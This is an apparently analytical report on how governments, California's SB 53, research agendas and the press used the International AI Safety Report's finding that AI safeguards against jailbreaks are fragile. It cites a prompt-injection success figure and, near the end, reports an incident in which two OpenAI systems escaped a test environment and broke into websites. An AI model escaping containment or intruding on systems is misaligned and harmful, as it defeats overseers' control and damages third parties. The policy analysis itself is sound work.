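Companies had started adding safeguards when they couldn't rule out a danger. Some of them also define acceptable risk in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. They also expect precautions to fail sometimes, and their chapter on risk management includes a section on how societies could withstand the results, for example by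 strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools to detect AI-generated content.

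## How governments, advocates and companies used the finding

Governments have often cited the International AI Safety Report since January 2025, but rarely for its finding on safeguards. They mostly cite it to show that experts from many countries take the risks of AI seriously. A law firm, a think tank and the technology press have paid more attention to the safeguard finding, mainly since late 2025.

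The International AI Safety Report 2025 said that attackers could get past trained safeguards with "low to moderate effort", but that it was unclear how often anyone did so to cause harm. From November 2025, Bengio and the other writers added that safeguards were improving. A summary that leaves out the uncertainty or the improvement makes the situation sound worse than the writers did.

A minister can cite or praise a report that changed none of the government's decisions. A later document is better evidence of influence if its writers explain what they took from the report, or if it repeats a distinctive phrase or list from it.

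### Britain and the Paris summit

The UK government announced the 2025 edition on 29 January in a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. It predicted that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". The release covers the speed of AI progress and the growth of AI agents, but does not mention jailbreaks or how easily users could get past the safeguards of leading chatbots. Its discussion of reducing risk mentions only "many challenges" and the prospect of progress.

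The UK government's release also made the report sound more like an agreement between governments than it was. It described the contributors as 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries" and three international bodies, but those countries and bodies nominated only the 33 members of the advisory panel.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, sent the report to the chair of the House of Commons science committee the same day. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament and correctly noted that the report makes no policy recommendations. It opens with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth and presents managing the risks as a condition for enjoying the benefits. The letter doesn't mention safeguards against misuse either.

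The two documents show that the government that commissioned the report did not treat weak safeguards as its main finding. Neither document misquotes the report, which covers far more than jailbreaks.

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, said in the British press release that the report would inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. But in the summit's best-known speech, US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Computer Weekly reports that he also criticised European regulation and cooperation with China.

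Neither the United States nor the UK signed the summit's closing statement, although the UK had paid for the report's staff. A government's support for the report therefore does not reliably predict which international commitments it will accept.

### From the report to a California law

The report's clearest influence on policy was in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The result came out in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report. They took three things from it:

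- the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks
- the distinction between harms with clear evidence, such as scams, and those with growing but unclear evidence, such as biological attacks
- the evidence dilemma, which they used to argue for policies that produce more evidence

Bommasani and colleagues kept most of the hedges but gave a much shorter time period in one sentence. Bengio and the other writers had reported that some experts thought AI could harm whole societies "within the next few years". Bommasani and colleagues used very similar wording but wrote "within the next few months". This may be a slip, but the difference would matter to a legislator deciding whether to wait for better evidence.

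Bommasani and colleagues cite separate research that found a jailbreak for one model can also work on many others. They conclude that someone who finds a flaw needs a way to warn every affected company. They also support legal protection for outside testers, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. Both ideas would produce better evidence about safeguards, whether or not the safeguards turn out to be weak.

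The California report shaped the final version of SB 53, which became law in California on 29 September 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", referring to the California report. The California Governor's Office (2025) similarly called the law "responsive to the recommendations". The International AI Safety Report can't have prompted the bill, because the bill's sponsor introduced it on 7 January, three weeks before that report came out.

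The law's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credit the California report. One finding also expresses concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The International AI Safety Report lists the same three risks in the same order, and the California report repeats them in nearly the same words. This is good evidence that the law's list came from the International AI Safety Report through the California report. Legislators also kept the uncertainty, writing only that there "is concern" that advanced AI "could" have such capabilities.

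The finding about jailbreaks had no similar visible influence on SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, how they reduce them, and how they use outsiders to check that those measures work. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A company whose model an expert could jailbreak in ten minutes could apparently comply, as long as it followed its published plan and described the risks honestly.

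Companies also don't have to report a jailbreak unless it leads to serious harm. For misuse, that means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. California will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents from January 2027. Nearly all harmful uses of jailbreaks will be too small to include, so readers will learn little about how often they happen.

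The law contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It exempts a risk if the model only provides information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is roughly what the International AI Safety Report calls a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline for comparison keeps rising. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exemption was one of several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

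Some of the influence came through people who contributed to both the International AI Safety Report and the California report. Rishi Bommasani helped write both, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers to both, and Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report. The same ideas might therefore have reached California even if the International AI Safety Report had never existed. The two reports also aren't fully independent, so a legislator who treats them as separate expert opinions will count some of the experts twice.

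### Research agendas and company policies

The International AI Safety Report was also an important starting point for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list that scientists drew up in Singapore in April 2025. By its own description, the list combines proposals from the report and other frameworks. Those frameworks include work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

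The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, again started from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and four senior advisers to the 2025 report sat on the update's 14-member steering committee. So did Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI.

The participant list in the digital edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), also includes ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and the technology companies Meta and ByteDance. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can still agree that safeguards need more research. But a list of priorities doesn't fund research, and only funding decisions or finished projects would show how much this one mattered.

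There is weaker evidence that the report influenced companies' own safeguards. According to PR Newswire, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year the report came out. But companies had already made commitments on AI safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when only the Interim Report existed. Anthropic and OpenAI also cited their own tests and forecasts to explain their stronger biological safeguards in 2025. The report may have added some pressure, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

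### How the wording changed in the updates

Australia's industry department accurately described the safeguard finding on its web page about the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. The page gives two key findings, one of which is that safeguards against misuse "have improved" but "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks". The department concluded that more research and practical solutions are needed.

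The official press release for the same update, as carried by PR Newswire, is more precise but more misleading. It says that sophisticated hackers can break safeguards "in roughly 50% of cases with just 10 attempts". That figure comes from tests of prompt injection, not from attempts to get a chatbot's help with a weapon, but few readers would guess that. The problem began in the update itself, which included the figure in its highlights. The Australian summary avoided it by leaving the figure out.

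### The 2026 edition without the United States

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The panel list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes the other 29 countries from 2025 but not the United States. The change may have come late, because the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues still described a panel with 30 countries.

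Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to questions. American officials may have objected to something in the report. They may also have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Vance's speech in Paris a year earlier fits either explanation. No public evidence connects the decision to the findings on safeguards.

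The report lost the official support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but this had little practical effect on it. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Many of the writers work at American universities such as Stanford and MIT, and several leading American AI companies reviewed the text.

The 2026 edition came out shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India, where the organisers planned to showcase it. Two of its forewords are by government ministers, and neither mentions jailbreaks. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, calls the report "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature" and that the evidence has significant gaps. He also calls for "responsible openness" of AI models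 and fair access to computing power.

The official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), is closer to the evidence. It says that many safeguards are improving but that risk management techniques "remain fallible". Its example of a failure, that some models behave differently in tests, isn't a jailbreak.

### The United Nations panel

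The United Nations set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, giving governments another scientific body to consult. According to Brookings (2026), the panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva in the summer of 2026, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. Bengio writes in the foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report that the report's narrower focus on emerging risks helps it complement the UN panel's work.

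The panel reached a much more alarming conclusion in September 2026, writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) reports that the panel was responding to an incident in July. Two OpenAI systems escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into several websites, including that of the AI company Hugging Face.

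This failure differed from a jailbreak because nobody was trying to get forbidden help from a chatbot. A filter that blocks questions about weapons would not have kept the two systems inside their test environment, and even a perfectly sealed test environment would not stop a customer from jailbreaking the finished product. The panel's sentence is therefore poor evidence that safeguards against misuse are getting worse.

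The UN panel recommended several overlapping precautions, such as limiting what AI agents can do, monitoring them in real time and being able to shut them down. This resembles the defence in depth that the International AI Safety Report describes. But the panel took the approach from aviation and nuclear safety, so the resemblance doesn't show that it was following the report.

### Press coverage and commentary

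Some early coverage focused on how quickly AI was advancing, such as TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, which had a later section on "nefarious" uses of AI.

A later Help Net Security article, *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, opens with the claim that AI keeps accelerating while its safeguards "move on uneven ground". It also describes how developers combine refusal training, filters and monitoring after release. The headline is true, but it doesn't show whether each new attack takes more work than the last.

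The headline of *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the 2026 edition by the German technology site heise online, states that existing safety practices "are insufficient". The article's text is more balanced, reporting that technical safeguards are improving but that people can still circumvent them, and that open-weight models are especially vulnerable. It also says that the report "calls for" measures such as stronger critical infrastructure, although Bengio and colleagues describe such measures without recommending specific policies.

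Lawyers at the firm Covington summarized the finding on their blog, Inside Privacy. They wrote that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass, but that attackers keep developing new techniques and still succeed "at a moderately high rate". The lawyers expect the evidence to become a reference point for several new regulations, but they don't name a regulation that the report has already changed.

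Advocates have more reason to strengthen the report's wording. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the report warned that future open-weight models are "likely to aid even moderately skilled actors in cyberattacks or biological experiments". The 2025 Executive Summary is more cautious, saying that open-weight models can make malicious use easier and that developers may be unable to monitor it. It uses "moderately skilled" to describe people who get around monitoring tools, a much easier task than carrying out a biological experiment.

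The table compares the wording of the main documents with the edition each one draws on.

| Document | Date | What it says about safeguards | What the edition said | What happened to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release | January 2025 | Nothing about jailbreaks | "Low to moderate effort"; unclear how often harm follows | General authority only |
| Kyle's letter | January 2025 | Nothing about jailbreaks | Same | General authority only |
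| Bommasani and colleagues | June 2025 | Cite other research on jailbreaks | Same | Not used for safeguards; mostly kept on other risks |
| PR Newswire release | November 2025 | Hackers succeed in "roughly 50% of cases" | Same figure, from prompt-injection tests | Improvement kept, context missing |
| Australian page on the update by Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | "Have improved" but "remain fragile" | Improving, but skilled attackers still succeed | Kept |
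| Centre for Future Generations | Undated | Open models "likely to aid" moderately skilled attackers | Open models can make malicious use easier | Weakened |
| heise online | February 2026 | "Insufficient" in the headline, improving in the text | Harder to bypass, but still possible | Dropped, then restored |
| Inside Privacy | February 2026 | Harder to bypass, but attackers often succeed | Same | Kept |

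The three documents from the first half of 2025 don't use the report's safeguard finding. The later ones do, partly because they summarise either an update about safeguards or a report with a narrower scope. None of the eight documents repeats the 2025 edition's point that it was unclear how often jailbreaks led to harm.

### One finding, several policies

People have used the weakness of safeguards to support different policies. The Centre for Future Generations worries that, without a universal standard, each company decides for itself whether an open-weight model is safe to release. It also values open models because they help small companies, governments and independent researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also starts from the facts that users can bypass a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall a released model. It argues for something between fully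 open and fully closed AI.

Supporters of open models can accept those facts and still favour openness. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that open models are now within 3% of the performance of leading closed ones, and that costs have fallen by a factor of up to 50 in three years. If open models are that close, releasing one more may add little risk, but any dangerous ability will also soon be available without safeguards. Mozilla's foundation helped review both editions of the International AI Safety Report.

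The security company Aikido uses the report to argue for a minimum set of enforceable technical requirements, such as containing prompt injections, but against regulating AI "as a scary monolith". Aikido would probably benefit if such requirements became law, because it sells security products and is likely to recommend protections it offers, though that doesn't make the requirements bad.

These conclusions differ because the safeguard finding does not cover what attackers do when a safeguard stops them. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help and a closed model's safeguards fail half the time. If no open model has the same ability, 500 people get the help. Safeguards that failed only a quarter of the time would cut this to 250, so research on safeguards looks very worthwhile.

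If an equally capable open model is available and everyone the closed model refuses switches to it, all 1,000 people get the help, however good the closed model's safeguards are. That possibility is an argument for stricter rules to stop the release of such open models. But if other countries will release them anyway, the money would be better spent on defences outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders.

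Real attackers fall somewhere between these extremes, since some would give up and others would lack the skill or equipment to run a large open model. The 2025 report doesn't estimate how many would switch, so its finding can't show which policy is best.
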